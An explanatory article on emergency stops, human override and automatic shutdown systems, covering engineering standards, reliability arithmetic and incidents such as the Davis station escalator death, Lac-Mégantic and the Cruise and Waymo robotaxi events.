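# Off-switches and human override for automated and AI control systems, and why they wear away

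## What it takes to stop an automated system

An automated control system senses, decides and acts in a loop without a person choosing each action. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots, refinery controls and driverless taxis all work this way. So do AI agents, which are AI models that use connected tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks. Such a system keeps acting until something halts it, so designers and regulators usually want a person to be able to stop it or take over. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that an American law of 1893 already required railroads running between states to equip their trains with continuous brakes, which let the driver control the speed of the whole train. Stops and overrides also become less effective in use, as operators disable a stop that trips too often, approve requests without reading them, or hand the checking over to another machine.

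### The control loop and where a person can enter it

A control loop has three parts. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a goal and computes a response, and an actuator carries out the response. In a car's cruise control, the sensor reads the speed, the controller compares it with the speed the driver set, and the actuator opens or closes the throttle. The car speeds up or slows down, the sensor reads the new speed, and the cycle repeats many times a second. In an AI agent, the files and tool replies that the model reads serve as the sensor. The controller is the model together with the ordinary software that runs it, and the actuators are its calls to outside tools.

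The loop corrects only errors its sensor can detect. If the speed sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps opening the throttle, and nothing inside the loop corrects this. Someone or something outside the loop has to intervene, and can do so at several points.

| Intervention | What the person does | Where it enters the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halts the hazardous process with a single action, whatever else the system is doing | Usually at the actuator, by cutting its power or applying a brake |
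| Override | Replaces the system's action with their own while the process goes on | Between controller and actuator |
| Approval gate | Gives or refuses consent while the system waits | Between controller and actuator, before anything happens |
| Pause | Holds the system where it is, ready to resume | At the controller, with the task and its memory intact |
| Reversal | Undoes an action already taken | In the world, after the actuator has acted |

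Real products combine several ways of stopping or overriding the AI. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, an entry in a catalogue of software designs from Australia's national science agency, combines four: a switch that turns the AI component off immediately, a human expert who approves or overrides its decisions, a fallback that returns the system to its earlier state, and a guard that lets the component run only under conditions fixed in advance. Its examples are Waymo's self-driving cars, which safety drivers can override, and Baidu's autonomous minibus, whose attendant takes manual control by braking. CSIRO also notes the drawback that once the AI component is off, performance depends on whatever remains. Switching off the automation in a moving car, for example, helps only if a driver is ready to steer.

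Of the five, reversal is possible in the fewest cases. A deleted file may be restored from a backup, but nobody can take back a message that has been read or a chemical that has been released.

Three phrases describe how closely a person is involved in an automated system's actions. Someone is *in the loop* when the system waits for their consent before it acts, as with an approval gate. Someone is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in, like a safety driver. A person who neither consents nor watches, or who has no means of stepping in, is *out of the loop*. Usage varies, which matters when a law or company policy uses one of these phrases. Perez cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who count a person as "in" the loop if they can intervene in an individual decision at all. This includes many supervisors whom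 engineers would place on the loop.

### The time condition

Whether a supervisor on the loop can really stop anything is partly a matter of arithmetic. Four things have to happen between the start of a fault and the end of the hazard. The person notices, decides to act, and reaches the control, and then the system takes some time to come to a safe state, meaning the condition in which the hazard has ended. The intervention works only if

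$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$

where every clock starts at the fault.

In a hypothetical example, a pump is filling a tank with solvent at 20 litres a second. The level sensor sticks when the tank has room for another 1,800 litres, and the controller keeps pumping, so the tank will overflow in 90 seconds. An operator glances at a separate gauge once a minute, needs 10 seconds to be sure that something is wrong and takes another 15 to walk to the stop button. The valve then takes 10 seconds to close, during which we conservatively assume full flow. These steps take 35 seconds, so the operator has to see the problem within 55 seconds of the sensor sticking. If the sensor sticks just after a glance, the next glance is a full minute later, and the tank overflows because the valve doesn't close until 95 seconds have passed. If it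 sticks at a random moment within the minute, the operator prevents the overflow in 55 cases out of 60, or about 92%.

If the flow doubles, the tank overflows in 45 seconds. The operator still needs the same 35, which leaves only 10 for noticing the problem, so the chance of being in time drops to 10 in 60, or about 17%. An operator who nearly always succeeded now usually fails, even though the person, the button and the valve haven't changed. At the original flow, a button beside the operator's chair would cut the walk to 2 seconds and the worst case to 82, which is within the limit.

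Rules cannot change some of these terms. Perez gives the example of a train, whose braking time follows from physics. Regulation can still limit speed and set the spacing between trains so that the brakes can stop a train in time. When nobody can shorten the left side of the inequality, the remaining option is to lengthen the right. The noticing term is the least stable of the four, because people check a system less often once it has proved reliable, a habit that researchers call complacency.

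Software can act so fast that a person has almost no time to intervene before the harm is done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent sells off an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations, and unwinding the trades afterwards is slow, costly and incomplete. The investor is nominally "on the loop" but can't step in soon enough to stop the sales. An approval gate addresses this by blocking each sale until the investor agrees. In some settings, though, waiting for approval is itself dangerous, such as when a car is about to hit something.

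### Davis station

Stop buttons were not enough on an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, just outside Boston, even though an escalator is about as easy to stop as a machine can be. Anyone may press the red button at the top or bottom, and the steps halt at once.

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of a descending escalator run by the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), and his clothing caught in the machinery. According to Kimberley Braddish's *Escalator accident*, a report for the Australian outlet The Nightly, McCluskey tried to unzip his coat and pull free as the fabric tightened around his neck, then collapsed. The escalator kept running. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that surveillance video shows about 12 people walking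 past before one of them called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. First responders found no pulse. They restored McCluskey's breathing, but he never came out of a coma and died on March 9.

Indifference explains only part of this. Perez notes that two riders did pull at McCluskey briefly before moving on, and that most of the others went by on a staircase alongside. Perez also points to a study of street cameras in several countries by Richard Philpot and colleagues, in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine of ten public conflicts. Yet nobody at Davis, including those willing to touch the trapped man, pressed a marked button a short reach away. In the terms of the inequality, noticing took a moment, reaching would have taken seconds and stopping almost no time, but the decision to use the button had still not been made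 after more than twenty minutes.

After the video came out in May, the MBTA responded with a public campaign, using digital signs in its stations to show riders where the red buttons were and tell them to press one and call 911 in an emergency, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. In June, an escalator in neighbouring Cambridge caught another person's loose clothing. Passers-by pressed the stop button and crews freed the person uninjured, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On July 31, the same escalator at Davis caught a woman's clothing as she reached the bottom. The rider ahead of her hit the button, and the woman injured her hand, according to the MBTA's account as reported by WHDH (2026), a Boston television station. Perez, relying on the Boston Globe, writes that the escalator was stopped within about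 two minutes of the accident.

The campaign may well have helped, but the comparison rests on a handful of accidents that differ in more than the signs. By July the death had been in the news for months. The July rescuer was also on the escalator, directly in front of the woman, whereas most of the February passers-by were on the stairs. Even two minutes may be too slow. McCluskey seems to have collapsed soon after his clothing caught, so a stop at that point might have come too late for him. Staff whose job includes stopping the machine can also take most of a minute. In a less serious accident in Washington, in which a rider with a pushcart fell backwards, the station manager shut the escalators down after about 57 seconds, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report from the capital's rail safety regulator.

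### Failing to stop, and stopping without cause

In the Davis case in February, nobody used the stop. Using a stop unnecessarily can also injure people, because an emergency stop on an escalator takes effect immediately and riders pitch forward. In May 2026, an escalator crowded with passengers from several trains halted with a jerk at Thiruvananthapuram Central railway station in India. A preliminary assessment cited by ThePrint found that someone had pressed the emergency stop. One passenger was hurt in a fall and two others had minor abrasions. Elevator World's *India's Southern Railway Orders Probe After Sudden Escalator Reversal* describes preliminary findings that the press may have been accidental, and that the brake then slipped and let the steps run backwards. If the brake had held, the mistaken press might have been only a nuisance.

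Pressing an escalator's stop button is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real emergency exceeds C/H, where C is the expected harm from falls and bruises in any sudden stop and H is the harm that stopping averts in a real emergency. If a strangling is a thousand times as bad as the injuries expected from a sudden stop, a rider should press the button when the probability of a strangling is above one in a thousand. Waiting for certainty is therefore a bad policy, though crowding raises C and therefore the threshold.

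Designers can lower C directly. For ordinary halts, some escalators have a "glide stop" that slows the steps over up to 60 inches, about a metre and a half, so that riders keep their balance. Laws instead penalise people for misusing the stop. London's railway byelaws, for instance, set a fine for setting off an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Enforcing such a penalty requires identifying the culprit, which is often impossible when anyone can press the button.

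Making a stop button more visible also reduces one of the two errors while increasing the other. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Keeping the buttons hidden had reduced false stops but slowed rescues, which was a poor choice because a strangling is so much worse than a fall.

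### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device, and that anyone who sets one up has to settle four things. The first, which Perez calls technical affordances, is what can be stopped, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects. The second, interruption authority, is who may stop it and over whose objection. The third, epistemic triggers, is what evidence is enough to justify a stop. The fourth, epistemic standing, is whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

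An escalator is easy to stop. The whole machine can stop at once, anyone present may stop it, seeing a person in trouble is evidence enough, and no expertise is needed. Most other systems are harder to stop in at least one of these respects. In another of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent overheats a connected oven, and the only person in the kitchen is a child who can see the fire but has no account on the system and so no permission to intervene.

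Even experts can misread warnings. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, and the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

A California rule for oil refineries shows why Perez separates authority from standing, which look alike at first. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, so everyone's knowledge counts, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Perez then applies the scheme to some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm.

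The four questions are good for finding what a stop lacks, but they are a weaker guarantee that it will work, since all four had satisfactory answers at Davis in February. Perez acknowledges this gap and gives an example from aviation, where the people at the controls are professionals. When a landing approach is unstable, meaning the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up, the rules require the pilot to break off and go around. Pilots have the training, the authority, the instrument readings and a written duty to do so, yet they continue about 97% of unstable approaches.

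## How emergency stops and safety shutdowns are engineered

Most factory machines have a red emergency stop button. The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out what the button must do. Refineries and chemical plants also have shutdown systems that act automatically, without anyone pressing a button. Either kind of stop can sit unused for years, so a fault may go unnoticed until someone needs the stop.

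### The emergency stop button

Suppose a conveyor catches a worker's sleeve and a colleague hits the nearest red button. ISO 13850 requires that single action to be enough to trigger the emergency stop. The stop must work in every operating mode and override everything else the machine is doing, except other protective functions such as those that release trapped people or put out fires.

The button then latches, or stays pressed, and no start command has any effect until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it must not restart the machine; a person still has to press the start control. Without these two rules, the conveyor could start again while the colleague was freeing the sleeve. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, add that people should be able to release the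 button only at the place where it was pressed, so that they can see whether the danger zone is clear.

ISO also requires designers to build the emergency stop so that nobody has to think about the consequences before using it. Designers must therefore account for the harm a sudden stop may do, and choose a braking rate and shutdown order that create no new hazard. Sometimes part of the machine has to stay on. A magnetic chuck, for example, holds a workpiece magnetically, and if it lost power while the machine was still turning, the workpiece could fly off.

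Each emergency stop button should normally stop the whole machine. Designers may divide a large installation into zones if stopping everything would create further hazards or disrupt production needlessly, but then anyone standing at a button must be able to tell what it stops.

ISO treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other safeguards, not a replacement for them. Werner and colleagues warn that high voltage may remain at the motor terminals after an emergency stop, so an electrician has to disconnect the supply separately before doing electrical work.

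### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the electric motor's power.

In a category 0 stop, the machine immediately cuts power to the motor, which coasts to a halt. Werner and colleagues give the example of a drive that loses power when someone opens a guard. This is the simplest method, and it works well if the moving parts stop quickly without braking or can do no harm while they coast.

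A category 1 stop uses the motor's power to brake the machine and cuts that power only once the machine is stationary. Sugar factories need this for their centrifuges, whose drums weigh tons. An unbalanced load could make the drum break loose, and cutting the power immediately would leave it spinning for too long.

In a category 2 stop, the machine brakes and the power stays on. A machine tool operator may need to open the guard and measure a half-finished part, and without power the tool would lose its exact position. The motor uses that power to hold still, and a monitoring function cuts the power if it detects movement.

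An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. The better category depends on the run-down time, which is the time from pressing the button to the machine coming to rest. Run-down time is the stopping term in the earlier time condition, and for some machines, such as presses, designers must keep it below a fixed limit.

### Why the stop must not depend on the controller

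In a Category 1 stop, the electronics that drive the motor also have to brake it. If the fault is in those electronics, the command to slow down may do nothing, or the motor may speed up.

Werner and colleagues compare two ways of dealing with this. The cheaper one orders the drive to brake, waits for a fixed time and then cuts the power. Nothing checks the braking during the wait, so a centrifuge with a faulty drive could accelerate until the timer ran out. In the other design, a separate safety function compares the actual speed with the expected slowdown and cuts the power as soon as they differ. Werner and colleagues consider this design essential for the centrifuge.

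In any automated system, if a stop command passes through the controller, the fault that made the stop necessary can also block the command. The European Union's Machinery Regulation therefore requires that a fault in a machine's control system not prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Where safety requires it, self-propelled machines must also have an emergency brake with a fully independent control, in case the main brake fails. For machines that learn, the regulation prohibits both the machine and its operators from making any change to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase.

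The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Since July 2026 it has been the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add the detailed AI requirements.

A safety function doesn't always need a separate device to be independent. If a motor accelerates very fast, an external monitor may not detect a fault and cut the power in time to prevent harm. Werner and colleagues note that safety functions inside the drive react much faster. These functions also need fewer parts, but the designer has to show that a fault in the drive's ordinary functions cannot disable them.

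### Fail-safe design and the dead-man's control

A stop that needs electricity will not work in a power cut. Engineers therefore usually design the system to enter its safe state when it loses energy, an approach called *de-energise-to-trip* ("trip" means an automatic shutdown). *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, explains it with a shutdown valve on a pipe. In normal operation, an electric current keeps a small pilot valve energised, which lets compressed air hold the main valve open against a spring. To shut the pipe, the safety system switches off the current, which lets the air escape and the spring close the valve. A cut cable, a dead controller or a loss of air pressure also closes the valve.

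Many industrial brakes work this way too. Springs press the brake on, and it takes power to hold it off.

The disadvantage is that every broken wire stops the plant, and each false trip costs money and gives staff a reason to distrust the system. The opposite design, *energise-to-trip*, avoids those stoppages but may fail silently. It makes sense where a false trip is dangerous, as with a system that floods a room with fire-suppressing gas. Perez notes that de-energise-to-trip is the dominant practice in process plants but that IEC 61511, the industry's safety standard, does not require it. In their slides *Energise to trip*, the safety consultants Foord and Howard found that published guidance on the choice amounted to a paragraph or two, and asked whether engineers were taking the answer for granted.

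Cutting power isn't always safe. A robot arm or lift platform that loses motor power may drop its load, so these machines need a brake that holds without power. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the accident it was supposed to prevent.

A dead-man's control applies the fail-safe idea to the operator. The machine runs only while someone keeps holding a handle, pedal or button, so it stops if the person collapses or is thrown clear. Hand-held tools rely on this. Neither ISO 13850 nor the EU regulation requires them to have an emergency stop, but the regulation requires that they pose no risk of continuing to run after the user lets go.

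Someone who is frightened or gets an electric shock may clench their hand instead of letting go. Robot technicians and others who work close to moving machinery therefore often carry a three-stage switch. The machine can move only while the switch is held in the middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it all the way stops the machine.

The EU regulation has a similar rule for driverless mobile machines. They must have a function that lets a remote supervisor receive alerts and order a stop, and they must not be able to run unless that function is active. This ensures that the connection works, but not that the supervisor is paying attention. A held-down button has the same weakness because it registers only pressure.

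### Safety instrumented systems

To protect a solvent tank whose level sensor is stuck, a plant would normally add an automatic shutdown system, called a *safety instrumented system*, rather than rely only on an operator checking a second gauge. This system has its own level sensor, which signals a small dedicated computer called a logic solver when the liquid reaches a set height. The logic solver then shuts the inlet valve.

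*Safety instrumented functions and systems*, a textbook chapter, describes a safety system's sensors and logic as separate from the ordinary control system. If the tank's shutdown system shared the controller's sensor and that sensor stuck, the shutdown system would receive the same wrong reading and do nothing. The safety system sometimes has its own valve, but it may instead force the ordinary control valve shut. This saves a valve, but if the control valve jams open, neither the controller nor the safety system can close it.

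Perez describes the automatic shutdown as one of several protective layers in a plant. The operator's response to an alarm comes before it, and relief valves and physical containment come after it. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, allows an ordinary safety alarm and the operator's response to count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. If a plant claims a larger reduction, the alarm and response count as a safety instrumented system and have to meet the stricter standard. The operator in the tank example, who misses about one overflow in twelve, is close to the tenfold limit.

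Two standards govern these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. They grade each safety function by its *safety integrity level*, or SIL. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it will fail when needed:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
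|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

To qualify for a level, a system must meet the standards' requirements for its design process, software and fault tolerance, as well as the probability target. These are needed because a calculation based on random hardware failures doesn't account for mistakes in the specification.

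### How the test interval changes the probability of failure

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes safe failures, which may cause a false trip, from dangerous ones, which may keep the safety system from working when it is needed. Staff learn of a false trip immediately. The system's self-checks reveal some dangerous failures, but the rest are *undetected*. For example, a shutdown valve that has stood open for three years may have seized, and nobody will know until the system tries to close it.

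The remedy is a *proof test*, in which technicians make the system operate and repair whatever has failed. Between tests the chance of a hidden failure keeps growing. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures per hour and assume that it is constant. If the system was in perfect order after its last test, the probability that it has failed by time $t$ is

$1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$

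where the approximation holds as long as $\lambda t$ is small. An emergency could come at any moment between two tests, so what matters is the average over the test interval $T$:

$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises in a straight line from zero to $\lambda T$, so its average is $\lambda T/2$.

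Suppose a single channel, consisting of one sensor, one logic solver and one valve, has 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, or one in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with a yearly test the average probability that the shutdown fails when needed is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088. That is roughly one emergency in 114, which puts the channel in the SIL 2 range. If the plant tests only every four years, the average rises to 0.035, or one in 29, and the same equipment falls in the SIL 1 range. Just before the four-yearly test, the probability reaches 7%.

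This channel leaves the SIL 2 range when the test interval exceeds 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, so delaying a yearly test by eight weeks is enough to take it out of range. Postponing the test has visible benefits, because the plant keeps producing and the technicians can do other work, but nothing in the control room shows that the channel is now more likely to fail when needed.

The formula also assumes, optimistically, that each test finds every hidden fault. A test might confirm that the valve moves but not that it shuts tightly. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the dangerous failures and the other 10% stay hidden for the system's whole 12-year life. The first group contributes 0.9 × 0.0088, or 0.0079. The second contributes 0.1 × 0.000002 × 105,120 / 2, or 0.0105. The total is about 0.018, which is SIL 1 even though nobody missed a test. How technicians carry out the test can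 therefore matter as much as how often they do it, so a paper on test procedures that Bell co-wrote for the process industry sets requirements for the competence of the people responsible as well as for the procedure.

### What a second channel adds

An obvious way to improve the odds is to install two channels, either of which can shut the valve or close a second one. The shutdown then fails only if both have failed. If their failures are independent, the probability of this at time $t$ is $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages to

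$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3}$

With the same equipment and a yearly test, this comes to about 0.0001. The second channel appears to make the shutdown 86 times as reliable.

Real channels are seldom independent, however. Two sensors from the same batch can share a manufacturing defect, the same sludge can clog both, and a technician who calibrates one wrongly will probably do the same to the other. Engineers call these *common-cause failures* and usually represent them by a fraction $\beta$ of all dangerous failures that disables both channels at once. The average becomes approximately

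$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{((1-\beta)\lambda T)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta \lambda T}{2}$

The second term has the same form as the single-channel formula because a failure that hits both channels leaves no backup. Setting $\beta$ to 10%, a plausible value chosen for illustration, gives the following results.

| Arrangement | Tested every year | Tested every four years |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 (SIL 2) | 0.035 (SIL 1) |
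| Two channels, fully independent | 0.0001 (SIL 3) | 0.0016 (SIL 2) |
| Two channels, 10% common cause | 0.00096 (SIL 3) | 0.0048 (SIL 2) |

The improvement from the second channel shrinks from a factor of 86 to about 9, and the common causes account for more than nine tenths of the remaining risk in the yearly case. A third identical channel would hardly help. Making the channels different would help more, for instance by measuring the level with a float in one and with pressure in the other, or by having different people calibrate them. Postponing the test still lowers the safety rating by a full level in every row.

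Two channels also double the opportunities for a false trip, since either can stop the plant. Many plants therefore install three and shut down when any two agree, so a single faulty sensor can't stop production. However, any two hidden failures then disable the shutdown, which makes the risk from independent failures about three times as large as with two channels. The difference in total risk is much smaller once realistic common-cause failures are included, and operators are less tempted to switch the system off when there are fewer false trips.

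### Triton

These calculations cover parts that wear out or break by chance, but not deliberate attacks. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia found malicious software, later named Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, which are the computers that bring the plant to a safe state. The staff discovered the intrusion only because the software accidentally shut the plant down.

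An attack of this kind amounts to an extreme common-cause failure. Someone who can reprogram one safety controller can probably reprogram an identical one beside it, so a second channel may add almost no protection. We can't infer from one case how often such attacks happen, and the number of known cases is a poor guide because this one came to light through the attackers' mistake. The case does show that attackers consider the shutdown system worth targeting in its own right, presumably because disabling it removes the protection against whatever they do to the rest of the plant.

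The new EU machinery regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by third parties. Machines must also record interventions in their safety-critical software, whether legitimate or not, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

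## When stopping is itself dangerous

A conveyor does no further harm once it stops, so its safe state is to be stopped. Other systems can be dangerous when they stop abruptly or in the wrong place. A chemical reactor still holds hot, reacting liquid after the power goes off, a halted train is in the way of the next one, and a driverless car that stops at a junction may block an ambulance. Designers of these systems have to work out which stopped condition is safe and how to reach it, and someone may have to keep the system safe afterwards.

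### Shutting down a plant in order

In some chemical reactors, pumps feed in raw material, a stirrer mixes it, and cooling water carries away the heat of the reaction. Cutting all the power stops the feed, the stirrer and the cooling, but the material already in the vessel keeps reacting and giving off heat.

Suppose the reactor holds 10 tonnes of liquid and the reaction gives off 500 kilowatts. If the cooling stops, and each kilogram takes 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree Celsius, the liquid heats up by 1.5 degrees a minute. As a rule of thumb, a reaction doubles its speed with every 10 degrees of warming, so the heating accelerates. Starting from a rate of $r$ degrees a minute, and ignoring the raw material that the reaction uses up, the temperature runs away after

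$t = \frac{10}{r \ln 2}$

minutes, or about 9.6 in this case. The first 10 degrees take 4.8 minutes, the next 10 take 2.4 and the next 1.2. A real reaction eventually runs out of material, but the pressure may burst the vessel first.

An ordered shutdown closes the feed first and leaves the stirrer and cooling on. Once the reaction has died down, operators lower the pressure, drain the vessel and switch off the pumps. A category 1 stop applies the same principle to a motor by braking it before cutting its power.

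American law recognizes that stopping can be dangerous, even in an emergency. Perez notes that when a federal court halts work because of an imminent danger, its order may not exclude the people needed to shut down in "a safe and orderly manner". Federal rules also leave emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Other workers who see a hazard have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. Refusing may protect them, but it leaves the plant running.

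California went further after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond on August 6, 2012. A leaking pipe burst while staff were dealing with it and the unit was still running. The smoke led 15,000 residents to seek medical treatment, according to United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management*. An evaluation by Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, found that Chevron's own experts had recommended measures against the corrosion in five reports, and that managers had not carried them out.

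*Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, from the California Department of Industrial Relations, contains the resulting rule, which took effect in October 2017. As mentioned earlier, it lets any employee recommend a full or partial shutdown and lets the operator in charge order one. Employees, including contractors' staff, may also refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm. The employer must document both recommendations and shutdowns, so a record exists even when the operator rejects a recommendation.

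This arrangement keeps untrained people from shutting a unit down in the wrong order. But passing a warning on takes time, and the operator may misjudge it, as the staff at La Porte misjudged their alarms. The evidence on results is mixed. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action* reports significant safety improvements at refineries under the rule, but also an elevated rate of disruptions that have led to fires, injuries or excess emissions. The rule also changed much else, including how refineries analyse hazards, so we can't tell from these results what the power to recommend a shutdown contributed.

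### Stopping one train among many

Railway signals normally admit only one train at a time into each stretch of track. A train that halts therefore holds up the trains behind it, and if the signals don't protect it, the next train may run into it. According to Perez, the guard of a stalled train on London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898 had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail, which went off under the next train's wheels and warned its driver to stop. Later crews could instead clip a wire across the rails, so that the signalling system registered the track as occupied and set the signals to danger.

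A passenger may be the first to see smoke in a carriage, but can't know where the other trains are or whether it is safe to get off. On the London Underground's Central line, the passenger alarm therefore applies the brakes only if at least part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, where an emergency is easier to handle, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

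On August 25, 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a busy train as it left Holland Park. Someone pulled the alarm within seconds. The train stopped after about five metres, with its front carriage partly in the tunnel and all its doors locked. The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers reportedly shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight".

The driver called the control room 47 seconds after the stop. Staff at the previous station had already reported a burning smell, but nobody told him. One controller didn't know about the report, and the other, who was just starting a shift, didn't at first connect it with the alarm. The driver then left his cab to investigate.

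The driver was not allowed to open the doors straight away, because passengers in the tunnel might have stepped into the gap beside the train and touched a live rail. The rules required him to find out what was wrong, decide whether opening the doors was the right response, and then follow one of several procedures, depending on how many doors were in the tunnel. Most passengers heard no announcement and saw no staff. About 100 seconds after the stop, passengers began climbing out through the gaps between carriages, and around 13 people, including children, did so. The driver opened the doors along the platform just under four minutes after the stop. There was no fire and nobody reported an injury, but another train had stalled in the tunnel behind.

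The alarm and the brakes both worked as designed, but the staff needed nearly four minutes to let people off, and some passengers were not willing to wait even two.

Passengers again evacuated themselves in 2023, when an alarm stopped a smoky train with two cars in the tunnel and four at the platform. About 100 of some 500 passengers got out, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). Railway Gazette reported that Andrew Hall, the chief inspector of rail accidents, said staff training had used the earlier Holland Park incident as an example for some years and then dropped it. Hall thought that knowledge of its lessons might have faded since.

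### Keeping a stopped train in place

A train can also become dangerous after it has stopped. Perez recounts that on the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept supplied with air.

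That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. This cut off the air supply to the brakes, which weakened as the pressure leaked away. Just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Switching off the locomotive was a sensible response to the fire, but it also disabled part of the braking that held the train. Spring-applied brakes like those on many industrial machines would have held. Canada's transport ministry responded by ordering railways to secure the cabs of unattended locomotives against intruders. It also prohibited them from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track if it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

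### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first, and either can be the wrong choice.

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. Clearing the lane would have been reasonable after a minor collision, but the software had not recognised that a person was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that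 month.

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

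In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) dates the surge to about 5 p.m., about five hours after the first signals failed. It suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

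An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the Saturday before, and thinks busy staff left many more unreported. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the cars still had to get off the streets.

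### Why remote assistance became a bottleneck

A small remote team can support a large fleet if the cars need help at different times. A power cut makes many cars need help at once, much as a common-cause failure disables two safety channels together.

Let $N$ be the number of cars, $C$ the number of requests that the team can answer per minute, $T$ the average driving time between one car's requests, and $W$ the average wait for an answer. Each car sends one request every $T + W$ minutes, so the fleet sends $N/(T+W)$ a minute. When the team is overloaded, this settles at the team's limit, $C$, which gives

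$W = \frac{N}{C} - T$

A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars has a team of ten people who each need 30 seconds per request, so $C$ is 20 a minute. If each car needs help once an hour, the fleet sends about 13 requests a minute, and waits are short. If a blackout makes each car ask after every 20 minutes of driving, the average wait becomes 800/20 − 20, or 20 minutes, and half the fleet is stopped at any moment. Waymo's actual figures may be quite different. At a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

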